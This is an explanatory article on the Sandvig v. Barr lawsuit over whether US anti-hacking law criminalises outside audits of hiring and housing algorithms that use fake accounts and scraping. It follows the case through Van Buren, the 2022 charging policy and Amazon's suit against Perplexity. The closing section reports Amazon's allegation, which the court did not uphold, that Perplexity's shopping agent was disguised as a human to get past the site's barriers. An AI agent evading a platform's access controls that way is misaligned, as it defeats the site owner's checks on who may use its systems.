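# Sandvig v. Barr: does US anti-hacking law forbid outside audits of algorithms?

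## What did the researchers want to do, and why did they fear prosecution?

*Sandvig v. Barr* was a lawsuit about whether it is a crime in the United States to break a website's rules in order to study the site. Four university researchers and a news organisation filed it against the US Attorney General in June 2016, with lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). They wanted to find out whether housing and hiring websites treat people differently by race or sex. To do this, they needed fake accounts and automated visits, which such sites commonly forbid in their terms of service, the contract a website sets for its users. The researchers feared that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, made breaching that contract a federal offence. The case's 2018 ruling is named *Sandvig v. Sessions* because a different Attorney General was in office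 at the time. In March 2020 Judge John Bates held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not by itself a crime under the CFAA.

The plaintiffs wanted to conduct an outside audit, which is a test of a system's behaviour by people who do not work for its owner and have not asked the owner's permission. Some sites require advance permission for research, but asking for it was not much of an alternative. The plaintiffs pointed out in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016) that an owner is more likely to grant permission to someone who means to praise the site than to someone who means to criticise it.

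### The Access Provision

The suit concerned one clause of the CFAA, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)(C), which the court called the Access Provision. It applies to anyone who obtains information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Congress never defined "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer with authorization and then using that access to get or change information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter".

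The other elements of the offence exclude almost nobody. A protected computer includes any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2018) that this covers just about every machine connected to the internet, including web servers. "Obtaining information" doesn't require copying or theft. Judge George Wu reasoned in *United States v. Drew* (2009) that a person obtains information simply by contacting a website and reading its response. Every ordinary visit to a website therefore meets every element of the crime except the one about authorization, so if terms of service determine who has authorization, a company's lawyers decide which visitors are committing a crime.

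A first offence carries a fine, up to one year in prison, or both. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the offence furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong, such as deliberately inflicting emotional distress), or if the information was worth more than $5,000. Anyone with an earlier conviction under the same section faces up to ten years. Attempts and conspiracies are also punishable. Prosecutors do not have to show that the offender caused or intended harm.

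### From paired testers to sock puppets

The researchers wanted to use paired testing, a method much older than the web. Civil rights groups and government agencies use it because a landlord who turns away Black applicants rarely gives the reason, and a single applicant cannot know what others were told. Two people who differ in one protected trait, such as a Black and a white tester, pose as equally qualified home-seekers and make the same enquiry. If the agent shows the white tester more homes across many pairs, race is the most likely explanation.

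US law has long tolerated the lying that paired testing involves. The Supreme Court recognised in 1982 that testers can sue under the Fair Housing Act, and since 1987 Congress has provided for federal funding of private groups that run such tests. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has carried out a national study about once a decade since the 1970s. In the study published in 2013, which covered 28 metropolitan areas, agents mentioned and showed fewer homes to Black, Latino and Asian testers than to white testers. Researchers who study hiring often send employers two invented applications, differing only in a signal of race or sex, instead of using actors. According to research cited in the plaintiffs' complaint, white testers in recent paired tests of employers had received about twice as many callbacks or job offers as Black testers.

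Online, a program often does the work the agent did, and the auditor replaces the human tester with a sock puppet, a fictitious user profile used to test how a system treats people with particular traits. The plaintiffs argued that no other method would work. Even if a company handed over its code, auditors could not tell from it how the system behaves in practice, because that depends on changing data, outside vendors and users' habits.

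For example, suppose researchers create 100 sock puppets and have each one search the same property site for a two-bedroom flat in the same city. Every puppet sees about 10 advertisements for homes in the wealthier districts. For the next three weeks, 50 of the puppets visit websites whose readers are mostly white, and the other 50 visit websites whose readers are mostly Black. Then all of them repeat the search. The white-coded puppets now see 12 such advertisements on average, and the Black-coded puppets see 8. Only the browsing histories differ by design, so they probably caused the gap of four. Chance can also produce gaps, so one pair of puppets would not be enough. The result is weak evidence if two white-coded puppets often differ from each other by four, but much stronger if they rarely differ by more than one.

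The example also shows why an auditor breaches a site's contract terms. The puppets are fake by design, and because no one can record thousands of advertisements by hand, researchers use scraping, the automatic recording of web page contents. The plaintiffs checked the terms of 20 well-known sites. All ten housing sites banned scraping, and seven of them banned false information. All ten employment sites banned both, and four also banned holding more than one account.

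### The plaintiffs and their plans

Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, and Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, planned to study property websites. These sites typically show the same ordinary listings to everyone who makes the same search at the same time, but advertising networks choose the advertisements around the listings using a profile of each visitor's past browsing. Sandvig and Karahalios would first use published research and marketing statistics to find websites whose visitors are mostly of one race, and keep those that belong to the same advertising networks as the property sites. A bot, a program that browses as a person would, would then pose as a number of fake users, called sock puppets. Each puppet would make a baseline search for homes, browse for several weeks in a way typical of a particular race,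 and return to the property site from time to time. The researchers would scrape what it saw on each visit and compare the number and location of the homes, both between puppets and for the same puppet over time. Many of the websites the bot would visit banned bots, and the property sites banned scraping.

Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, wanted to study hiring websites, where recruiters search a pool of job-seekers and get a ranked list. They would first open employer accounts, run searches such as "software engineer", scrape the rankings of real candidates, and estimate how strongly race, sex or age correlated with a lower rank. Because real candidates differ in too many ways to show what caused a lower rank, Wilson and Mislove would then create fictitious candidates and jobs. The fictitious candidates would vary in traits such as race but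 share one made-up detail, such as a high school that does not exist. Filtering a search by that school would return only the fictitious candidates, and the researchers could then compare their order with that of the real candidates.

This plan broke the bans on false information and, on many sites, the bans on automated collection. It was also the plan most likely to affect bystanders, since a real person might waste time applying for an invented job. Wilson and Mislove meant to prevent that by giving each listing a title such as "This is not a real job, do not apply", and to delete all the fake accounts and jobs afterwards. By the time the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its *Memorandum Opinion* in 2020, they had also committed to marking the invented candidates as not real and paying any fees the sites charged. Both pairs of researchers expected their work to have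 little or no effect on the sites' operations.

The fifth plaintiff was First Look Media Works, the non-profit publisher of the news site *The Intercept*. Its journalists wanted to investigate how websites use data and algorithms, though they had no single study planned. Their work would involve scraping sites whose terms of service forbade it.

### What a finished audit looks like

Wilson completed one such project while the suit was pending. Le Chen, Ruijun Ma, Anikó Hannák and Wilson published it in 2018 as *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*. The project resembles the observational stage of the plan described in court. They ran recruiters' searches on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder for 35 job titles in 20 US cities and collected data on about 855,000 candidates, according to the abstract on the blog beSpacific. The data included each candidate's rank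 in the results, profile details such as education and experience, and gender, which the researchers inferred.

In *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines*, a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Wilson presented the study as a test of both individual and group fairness. A ranking is fair to individuals if a man and a woman with equivalent profiles appear in about the same place. It is fair to groups if men as a whole and women as a whole are spread similarly through the list, whatever their profiles. The team also distinguished direct discrimination, where a ranking program uses gender itself, from indirect discrimination, where it uses something correlated with gender. They found that the three sites did not use inferred gender as an explicit factor in their rankings, so any remaining gap between men and women would have to come from other features of the profiles or of the ranking.

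Later audits of the same kind have been less favorable to the sites. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) examined real rankings from LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters and found that minority groups were under-represented in the early ranks for many searches. Its researchers cautioned that some of the disparity may be difficult or impossible to remove from those ranks.

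### The prosecutions behind the fear

No prosecutor had threatened any of the plaintiffs. They feared prosecution because of what the Justice Department had written and two cases it had brought. The department told prosecutors in its manual on computer crime that it was "relatively easy to prove" that a defendant had only limited authority where written restrictions, such as terms of service, set the limits. Its 2014 charging policy discouraged cases based on terms of service alone but did not rule them out.

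*United States v. Drew* was the more alarming precedent. Prosecutors alleged that in 2006 Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, and others created a MySpace profile for an imaginary 16-year-old boy, "Josh Evans", used it to flirt with Megan Meier, a 13-year-old former classmate of Drew's daughter, and then had "Josh" turn on her. Meier killed herself the same day. The felony charges under the Access Provision required proof that Drew had broken MySpace's terms in order to inflict emotional distress. The jury acquitted her of those charges but convicted her of the misdemeanour version of the offence, which requires no such purpose. The government conceded that its only basis for calling the access unauthorized was the breach of MySpace's terms.

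Wu threw the conviction out in 2009, but his reasoning gave researchers limited reassurance. He accepted that a website's terms can define authorized access, and noted that most courts to consider the question had agreed. But he found that a criminal conviction based only on breaking those terms was unconstitutional, because it would make the law so vague that the police had too much discretion and citizens too little notice. He observed that Meier herself had broken MySpace's terms by joining before she was 14.

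Drew's case involved cruelty to a child, and no auditor proposed anything like that. But the misdemeanour was based on a false profile with a false age, which is essentially what a sock puppet is. Wu was a trial judge in California, so his ruling did not bind courts elsewhere.

*United States v. Lowson* is weaker support for the fear. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Four Indicted in $25 Million Scheme Defrauding and Hacking Ticketmaster* (2010), accused the operators of Wiseguy Tickets of buying more than 1.5 million tickets by fraud and reselling them. Their software allegedly posed as thousands of individual buyers and solved CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles meant to keep programs out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, urged the court to dismiss the case, warning that the prosecution could let website owners dictate what counts as a computer crime.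 Judge Katharine Hayden refused in October 2010, in an opinion reproduced in the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' addendum in *USA v. Andrew Auernheimer* (2013). She reasoned that prosecutors had alleged breaches of technical barriers as well as of contract, and that only a trial could show whether the two were distinct. The plaintiffs in *Sandvig* had no plan to resell anything or to defeat a site's security. But they did plan to use bots and false identities, as the ticket resellers had, and the prosecutors in *Lowson* had listed breaches of the sites' terms among their allegations.

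The risk of prosecution was probably small but real, and all four academics had already begun work that broke some site's terms. Mislove later testified that he worried about exposing his students to criminal charges. The plaintiffs also said that researchers might redesign their studies to comply with the terms and end up with weaker evidence.

### The complaint

On 29 June 2016 the five plaintiffs sued Loretta Lynch, then the Attorney General, in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The suit was a pre-enforcement challenge, meaning that the plaintiffs challenged the law without first being prosecuted under it. They took the Access Provision to cover any breach of a website's terms, and asked the court to declare it unconstitutional and bar the government from enforcing it. They did not argue that a proper reading of the provision would exclude their research.

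Their complaint contained four claims:

- Under the First Amendment's guarantees of free speech and a free press, they argued that the provision restricted far too much lawful expression in general, and their own testing, recording and publishing in particular.
- Under the same amendment's right to petition the government, they argued that a site could forbid criticism in its terms and so make it a crime to report discrimination to an agency or a court.
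- Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, they argued that the provision was too vague for ordinary people to know that it obliged them to obey a website's written terms.
- Also under the Fifth Amendment, they argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed private companies the power to decide what is a crime.

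## What did Judge Bates decide in 2018 and 2020?

In March 2018 Bates dismissed most of the suit but let Wilson and Mislove continue with one claim, because he thought the Access Provision made their fake accounts a crime. In March 2020 he concluded that it did not, and dismissed the rest of the case without deciding whether the First Amendment protects an auditor who lies to a website.

### Why the researchers could sue before anyone threatened them

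The government first argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, which requires people who sue in federal court to have suffered an injury or face a real prospect of one. Plaintiffs who challenge a law before it is enforced against them must show that they intend to do something in which they arguably have a constitutional interest, that the law arguably forbids it, and that they face a credible threat of prosecution. The federal appeals court in Washington is lenient about the threat when a law burdens speech. It accepts a believable statement that the plaintiffs intend to break the law, together with the ordinary expectation that the government enforces its laws.

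In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that nobody had threatened to prosecute the plaintiffs and that *Drew* and *Lowson* had both involved harmful conduct. But he thought the misdemeanour charge against Drew made their fear somewhat credible, and the government did not know whether other defendants had pleaded guilty to harmless breaches.

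Bates also found the government's assurances too weak. The Justice Department told prosecutors in its 2014 charging policy that "federal prosecution may not be warranted" if a defendant had only broken a website's terms. Bates thought this discouraged such cases "somewhat tepidly", and noted that courts normally look for an explicit statement that the government will not prosecute. At his suggestion, the government filed an affidavit from John Lynch, the head of the department's computer crime section. Lynch wrote that he did not "expect" a prosecution on such facts. Bates replied that unexpected things often happen, and that Lynch's prediction could not replace a commitment not to prosecute.

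The government tried again in 2019, after both sides had exchanged evidence and questioned witnesses under oath. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendant's Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019) quoted Wilson and Mislove as saying that they had no "concrete plans" for more research with fake accounts. Its *Defendant's Reply Memorandum in Support of Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019) added that neither side knew of any prosecution over an audit of an algorithm.

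But the researchers did not have to show that prosecution was likely. Wilson explained that by "concrete" he had meant having software, a timetable and students assigned to the work, and he had none of these. He already had funding and approval from his university's ethics board, and he and Mislove had named LinkedIn, Monster, Glassdoor and Entelo as targets. Lynch testified that a prosecution on similar facts was not "impossible". Bates again found that the two men had standing, though he thought it a closer call whether their plans were definite enough for a court to assess.

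### Food trucks and the First Amendment

The government argued more broadly that the First Amendment restrains the state, and websites are private property. In two cases from the 1970s, the Supreme Court had rejected the free-speech claims of people who wanted to hand out leaflets or picket in privately owned shopping centres. Bates answered that the internet is different, relying on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, even though private companies own the sites.

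Bates compared websites to the food trucks around the National Mall in Washington, which are private businesses in a public place. If a customer tastes the food and shouts to the queue that they should eat elsewhere, the truck's owner cannot have the customer arrested for saying so. Once the owner has boarded up the truck for the night, however, the police can arrest anyone who breaks in to look for the recipes, even someone who wants to expose bad ingredients. A paywall or the password on an email account is a barrier like the boards, but in Bates's view, contract terms on an account that anyone can open are not.

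He then found a plausible First Amendment interest in each part of the research:

- **Scraping** records information that the public can already see. Bates thought it no different in principle from using a tape recorder instead of taking notes, and at least six federal appeals courts had recognised a right to record some matters of public interest.
- **False identities** are lies, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court had rejected the idea that false statements in general fall outside the First Amendment. The researchers did not intend to defraud anyone.
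- **Publishing the results** is at the core of what the amendment protects, and some sites' terms restricted it.

The government objected that nobody has a constitutional right to gather information however they like. Bates agreed, but said the researchers were not asking for special access. They wanted to see what the sites showed the public without risking prison, and they accepted that a site might ban them or delete their accounts.

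The food-truck analogy can be challenged because the truck's customer stands on a public pavement, while a website's visitor uses the owner's computer. In 2019 the government urged Bates to reconsider, arguing that the legal protections for speech in a "public forum" apply only to property the government owns or controls. The plaintiffs did not defend the forum theory. In the ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2019), they argued instead that websites may police their own users as they like, and that the First Amendment applies because the government could prosecute people for what they tell a website. Bates never had to choose between the two theories, so his view of the internet as a public forum remains preliminary.

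### Why Sandvig dropped out of *Sandvig*

Bates had to decide what the Access Provision prohibited before he could rule on its constitutionality. Federal appeals courts disagreed about the phrase "exceeds authorized access". Some applied it to people who use information for a purpose the computer's owner has forbidden, while others applied it only to people who obtain information that is off limits to them.

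Bates chose the narrower reading. He compared the offence to being allowed into a house and then entering a room that the owner has declared off limits. The law's history partly supported this reading. In 1984 Congress had written the offence to cover people who used their access for "purposes" beyond their authorization, but in 1986 it replaced those words with a definition that does not mention purposes. Bates concluded that the offence depended on which information the researchers would obtain, not on their reasons, methods or plans for the data.

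On this reading, most of the research was legal. Scraping is a way of using pages that anyone may read, so a site's ban does not make it a crime. A bot is a tool, so using one is not a crime if the person running it is allowed to use the site. Sandvig and Karahalios's sock puppets would be legal too, because they would visit only pages open to everyone.

Bates treated Wilson and Mislove's fake accounts on hiring sites differently. An account holder can see information that the site tailors to that user and withholds from other visitors. He therefore saw the conditions for opening an account as limits on access, and concluded that anyone who used false information to meet them would break the law.

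Orin Kerr, a law professor whose work on computer trespass Bates cited repeatedly, had argued that a login page that admits any username and password appears to restrict access but works like a contract. Bates disagreed in a footnote, writing that although Facebook gives an account to anyone who asks, its members can see things that other visitors cannot.

The narrower reading also led Bates to dismiss most of the complaint. The claim that the provision restricted far too much speech in general failed because it assumed that the provision covered every breach of terms. The petition claim failed because it concerned terms against criticism, which limit how people use information rather than whether they can get it. Bates rejected the vagueness claim because, as he read the provision, it plainly covered fake accounts but not the rest of the research. He rejected the claim that the provision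 let private companies define crimes by comparing it to trespass law, where the legislature bans entry and each owner decides whom to let in.

That left the claim that punishing Wilson and Mislove in particular would violate their freedom of speech. Bates applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a significant interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Congress had wanted to prevent digital theft and trespass, but the government offered no evidence that prosecuting people for harmless lies at sign-up would help, and a separate section of the CFAA already punished fraud. Bates therefore allowed the claim to proceed.

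Sandvig, Karahalios and First Look were now out of the case because Bates thought their plans were legal. That was much of what they had wanted to hear, but they had no court order protecting them.

### What changed in 2020

Bates held a hearing in November 2019 and then asked both sides how they interpreted certain terms in the CFAA. The plaintiffs, who had relied on the Constitution for most of the case, then suggested they would accept a ruling that the provision did not cover breaches of terms of service at all. Bates adopted that reading in *Sandvig v. Barr*, which he decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia on 27 March 2020.

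Bates first interpreted the words "without authorization". Following the appeals court in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2019), he divided the internet into public and private pages. Nobody needs authorization to visit a public page. A page becomes private only when its owner puts a "permission requirement" in front of it, and a person commits the crime by getting past that requirement without permission. This reading fitted the law's origins, since a 1984 House of Representatives report had compared the offence to "breaking and entering".

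The case then depended on what counts as a permission requirement. The government thought that if a homepage told visitors they had to accept even one term before going further, anyone who continued and broke that term would be committing a crime. Bates held that breaking terms of service is not enough for criminal liability, for four reasons.

One reason was that terms of service give poor notice. They are long, dense and likely to change, and some sites only link to them at the bottom of a page. This reason did not fit the plaintiffs very well, since they had read the terms and knew they would be breaking them. But the law also applies to other visitors, few of whom read the terms.

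Bates was also troubled by the power the government's reading would give companies. He wrote that this reading risked turning "each webmaster into his own legislature", with a different criminal code on every site.

His other two reasons were rules for interpreting unclear laws. Under the rule of lenity, if a criminal law is still ambiguous after a court has applied the usual methods of interpretation, the court adopts the narrower reading. Under the principle of constitutional avoidance, a court choosing between two plausible readings prefers the one that avoids serious constitutional problems. If fake accounts were not a crime, Bates would not have to decide whether the First Amendment protected them.

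Two of these reasons were a change from 2018, when Bates rejected the argument about companies defining crimes and found the law clear enough that he did not need the rule of lenity. He attributed the change to "further reflection" and new evidence about the sites' terms.

### The authentication gate

Bates took his new test from Kerr. Under it, a person accesses a computer without authorization only by bypassing an authentication gate, a barrier such as a password that makes users show they are the people entitled to the information behind it. The essential question is whether the owner made access depend on who the user is and the person got in without passing that check, not whether the person broke through software.

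For example, suppose a hiring site lets anyone open an account by entering a name, an email address and a password. A researcher signs up under the made-up name "Daniel Reed" and logs in the next day with the same password. The site's terms forbid false names, but the researcher has not bypassed the login page, which checks whether the visitor is the person who opened the account. If the researcher had guessed a real applicant's password instead, the site would have let in someone the login page was meant to keep out.

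Bates concluded that Wilson and Mislove would not bypass any gate, because they planned to log in only with the usernames and passwords they had created for their tester accounts. He did not return to his earlier point about Facebook, so it is somewhat unclear why it no longer mattered that some information was reserved for account holders.

He still had to deal with people who "exceed" the access they have, which the CFAA defines in terms that depend on the word "entitled". The government argued that to entitle someone is to give them a right, and that because a computer's owner gives that right, the owner's written policies, such as an employer's rules or a website's terms, should determine how far it extends. This reading is reasonable, and several appeals courts had accepted something like it in cases about employees.

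Bates did not show that the government had misread "entitled". He repeated his concerns about notice and about companies defining crimes. He also noted that few courts had considered consumer websites, and that most of those had found that breaking a site's terms was not a violation. Because the ordinary methods of interpretation did not settle the question, he applied the rule of lenity. He acknowledged that his reading might not be "the only reasonable interpretation", and took no position on employers' policies.

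### The case for the website owner

The government's best First Amendment argument was about property. The U.S. Department of Justice pointed out in its reply that the leafleters and picketers in the shopping-centre cases had faced arrest for trespass, and the Supreme Court still held that the First Amendment did not protect them. The government argued that if police can remove an unwanted visitor from a shopping centre, prosecutors can enforce a website's decision to exclude people who lie about who they are. It also noted that another judge of the same court had read the District of Columbia's trespass law as covering people who get in by deception. Companies including LinkedIn and Monster had supplied evidence about fake accounts on their sites, and the government argued that enforcing the provision helped deter fraud and misinformation.

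Bates answered only part of this. He thought the comparison with land was imperfect because the internet is "inherently open and public" and people constantly move between and within sites. That is a reason to read the Access Provision narrowly, but he never reached the constitutional question, so he did not settle whether Congress could pass a clearer law against fake accounts.

A critic of Bates's ruling might cite *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003), a scraping dispute in which the appeals court in Boston suggested that an explicit statement on a website could be enough to make access unauthorized. A short, prominent warning would address much of Bates's concern about notice, but not his concern that companies would be deciding what is a crime. Bates pointed out in a footnote that the Boston court had decided the case on narrower grounds, which involved an existing court order.

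### What the ruling left open

Bates agreed with the researchers about what the law means, but he denied both sides' requests for judgment and dismissed the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. He issued no injunction against prosecuting the researchers. Because he is a trial judge, his ruling does not bind other courts, or even other judges in the same district.

The ruling is also limited to criminal liability for breaking the terms of consumer websites. Bates wrote that breaking those terms might still have consequences under other federal and state laws, which would include a lawsuit for breach of contract. The ACLU had told him that private lawsuits under the CFAA were not before the court.

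He expressly left two further questions open. One was whether a company can withdraw a particular person's permission to visit its public pages by sending them a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop. LinkedIn was then arguing in its own case that such a letter makes any further visit unauthorized. Nobody had sent one to Wilson or Mislove, so Bates did not decide the question, which leaves a serious gap for any auditor who receives a letter.

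The other question was whether using false or borrowed business credentials would be a crime. Some hiring sites ask employers to prove that they are real businesses, and Wilson had once used borrowed business information to get into CareerBuilder. When Bates asked about this, both researchers stated that their future work would not involve supplying real-world business information, such as a licence, to authenticate themselves. He therefore did not decide the question. An auditor who wants to see what recruiters see may well need such credentials.

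All five plaintiffs appealed, including the three whose claims Bates had dismissed in 2018. According to the docket on PacerMonitor (2020), the appeals court in Washington opened the case on 28 May 2020 and closed it on 10 June 2021. The ACLU of the District of Columbia's web page on the case, *Sandvig v. Barr* (2016), says the winning side appealed because the ruling was "just one judge's opinion" and no order prevented the government from prosecuting the researchers if it still disagreed. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked the appeals court to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. When that decision went the way they wanted, they dropped the appeal, so the appeals court never ruled on whether Bates was right.

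## What did Van Buren change, and what can still happen to an outside auditor?

The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (3 June 2021) made it much harder to prosecute anyone for breaking a website's terms of service. The justices neither endorsed nor rejected Bates's test, and they interpreted only the CFAA. A company that objects to an audit can still close the auditor's accounts or sue for breach of contract, and the CFAA may apply again once the company has told the auditor to stay out.

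### The officer and the licence plate

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. According to the legal archive Oyez, he falsely claimed to need more than $15,000 for his son's medical bills. Albo recorded the conversation and took the recording to the sheriff's office. The FBI then set up a sting in which Albo offered Van Buren money to look up a woman's licence plate and find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search in a state database with his own valid login, although his department allowed such searches only for police work. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and he received an 18-month sentence.

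Van Buren had permission to use the database, so the case depended on whether he had "exceeded authorized access", the phrase that had given Bates the most trouble. The definition refers to information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which meant an officer who could look up a plate for police work was not entitled to look it up for money. The Congressional Research Service explained that this reading would have let terms of service and other contracts set the limits of the crime. Van Buren's lawyers argued that "so" refers back to the earlier words about using a computer that a person has permission to access. On this reading, a person's reason for getting a record does not matter if they may get it through that computer at all.

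Six of the nine justices agreed with Van Buren. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the law calls for a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of each area within it. Van Buren could access the licence-plate records, so his search did not violate the CFAA, even though his motive was corrupt.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito. He thought a right to use property usually comes with limits. A valet, for example, may drive a customer's car only to park it. In his view, discomfort with how much conduct a law punishes "does not give us authority to alter statutes".

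That objection is stronger against Bates than against Barrett. Bates thought the government's reading of "entitled" was possible and relied on the rule of lenity to reject it. Barrett found that the text and structure of the law favoured Van Buren, so she did not need lenity. She treated the threat to ordinary people as further evidence, warning that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", including using a pseudonym on Facebook. Bates's result therefore has a firmer basis now than when he reached it.

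### Can a contract be a gate?

In a footnote, Barrett declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether a contract or policy can be one too. Kerr had urged the Court to require a technical barrier, and Barrett cited his work five times without settling the point, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The EFF reported Kerr's suggestion that leaving the question open may have been necessary to keep a six-vote majority. In the next footnote, which Lawfare highlighted, Barrett suggested that the inquiry might depend on authentication, such as whether a user has the right password. That is close to the authentication-gate test Bates had taken from Kerr, but the suggestion does not bind lower courts.

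For example, suppose a hiring site's terms let employers search for candidates only to fill real vacancies, and forbid university staff to open employer accounts. A professor opens one and runs test searches, breaking both rules. The first rule limits the purpose of a search, as Van Buren's department did, so breaking it is not a crime. The second is harder to judge because it is meant to keep the professor out entirely. Under Bates's test, breaking it is not a crime either, because the sign-up page never checks where anyone works. But if a contract can count as a gate, a prosecutor could argue that this rule closed the site to the professor.

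The EFF doubted that clever drafting would easily turn a contract term into a criminal barrier. The government had tried something similar in *Van Buren* by describing the rule about police work as a limit on access, but the Court rejected the argument. The EFF is probably right, but the Supreme Court has not yet ruled out a prosecution based on a term like the second one.

### The 2022 charging policy

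In May 2022 the Justice Department replaced the 2014 charging policy that Bates had found too tepid. The new policy, a section of the federal prosecutors' manual titled *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, forbids prosecutors to charge someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaking the terms of a web service available to the general public. It also lists "creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing, or rental websites" among the acts that may breach a contract but do not by themselves end a user's authorization. This closely matches what the *Sandvig* researchers wanted to do.

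The policy's description of public services may not cover sites that vet their users. It includes services that let people register "without human intervention", but a hiring site whose staff check each employer's credentials does not clearly fit. Bates had also left open what happens when an auditor supplies false credentials.

The department also told prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith security researchers. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer. Someone auditing for racial discrimination is not looking for a security flaw, so they probably do not qualify and have to rely on the policy's treatment of terms of service instead.

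Under an exception to the policy, if an auditor receives and understands an unambiguous cease-and-desist letter from a company, the department will treat any later access as unauthorized. The policy also gives defendants no rights they could enforce in court. It was still in the department's manual in May 2026, marked as last updated in May 2022, but the department can withdraw it. Prosecutors might then be able to charge people for research they did while it was in force, since they generally have five years to bring a federal case.

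A suit like *Sandvig* would be harder to bring today. Bates let the researchers sue partly because the government would not say explicitly that it would leave them alone. In its 2022 policy, the government comes close to saying so, which makes a credible threat of prosecution harder to show.

### What a company can still do

JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* pointed out that the policy has no effect on private lawsuits under the CFAA. Nor does it cover claims under other laws. The main risks as of December 2026 are as follows:

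| Route | Who can use it | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution under the CFAA | Federal prosecutors | Unlikely for a breach of terms alone; possible after a clear demand to stop |
| Private lawsuit under the CFAA | A site owner who has lost at least $5,000 in a year | Weak for public pages; stronger for password-protected areas after a demand to stop |
| Breach of contract | A site owner whose terms the auditor accepted | The most direct claim against fake accounts; the available damages are in dispute |
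| Trespass to chattels (interference with personal property, here a computer) | A site owner | Weak unless the audit harms or slows the computers |
| Wire fraud | Federal prosecutors | Requires a lie told to obtain money or property; largely untested for audits |
| Account ban | A site owner, without going to court | Easy to impose and hard to challenge |

Auditors also face risk under state anti-hacking laws, and the federal charging policy does not bind state prosecutors. California's law, for instance, defines "access" more broadly than the CFAA.

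### When the company says stop

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a site owner who brings a private suit must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or exceeded their authorization, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Most audits do no damage to a site, but the CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence as a loss, so the time a company's engineers spend investigating an auditor could bring the total to $5,000.

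The most important rulings on demands to stop accessing a site come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used its customers' logins, with their consent, to access Facebook. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked some of the company's internet addresses, but the company continued. The court held that continuing after the letter violated the CFAA, but that breaking Facebook's terms alone would not have.

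LinkedIn relied on a similar letter against hiQ Labs, which scraped public profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Van Buren*, and in April 2022 it reached the same result. The Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can view, because access to them is not restricted. So in the western states, a letter is a much greater threat to an auditor who uses accounts, as Wilson and Mislove planned to, than to one who visits only public pages.

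The ACLU has tried to extend *Sandvig* to these letters in a lawsuit that Amazon filed against the AI company Perplexity in November 2025. The suit concerns Comet, a browser with an AI agent that logs in to a user's Amazon account and shops for them. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the agent as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop, relying on *Power Ventures*.

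When Perplexity appealed, the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supported it in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They cited Bates's 2018 opinion to show that researchers need automated tools to study large platforms, and repeated his comparison of scraping to using a tape recorder. They also quoted his 2020 warning about turning each webmaster into a legislature. They argued that if liability depended on a letter, a company could still decide what is a crime and could use that power against researchers whose findings it disliked.

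Bates had expressly declined to decide this question, so the ACLU was asking the court to go further than he did. A letter, like a prominent warning on a site, resolves his concern about notice, but it still lets companies define crimes, which also concerned him.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity on 4 August 2026 without resolving the dispute over letters. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for that machine to carry out. The court reasoned that the agent is a tool, so the user is the one accessing Amazon. It limited this holding to the facts before it, and Cooley noted that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website directly from its maker's servers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider.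 On 10 September the court refused to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

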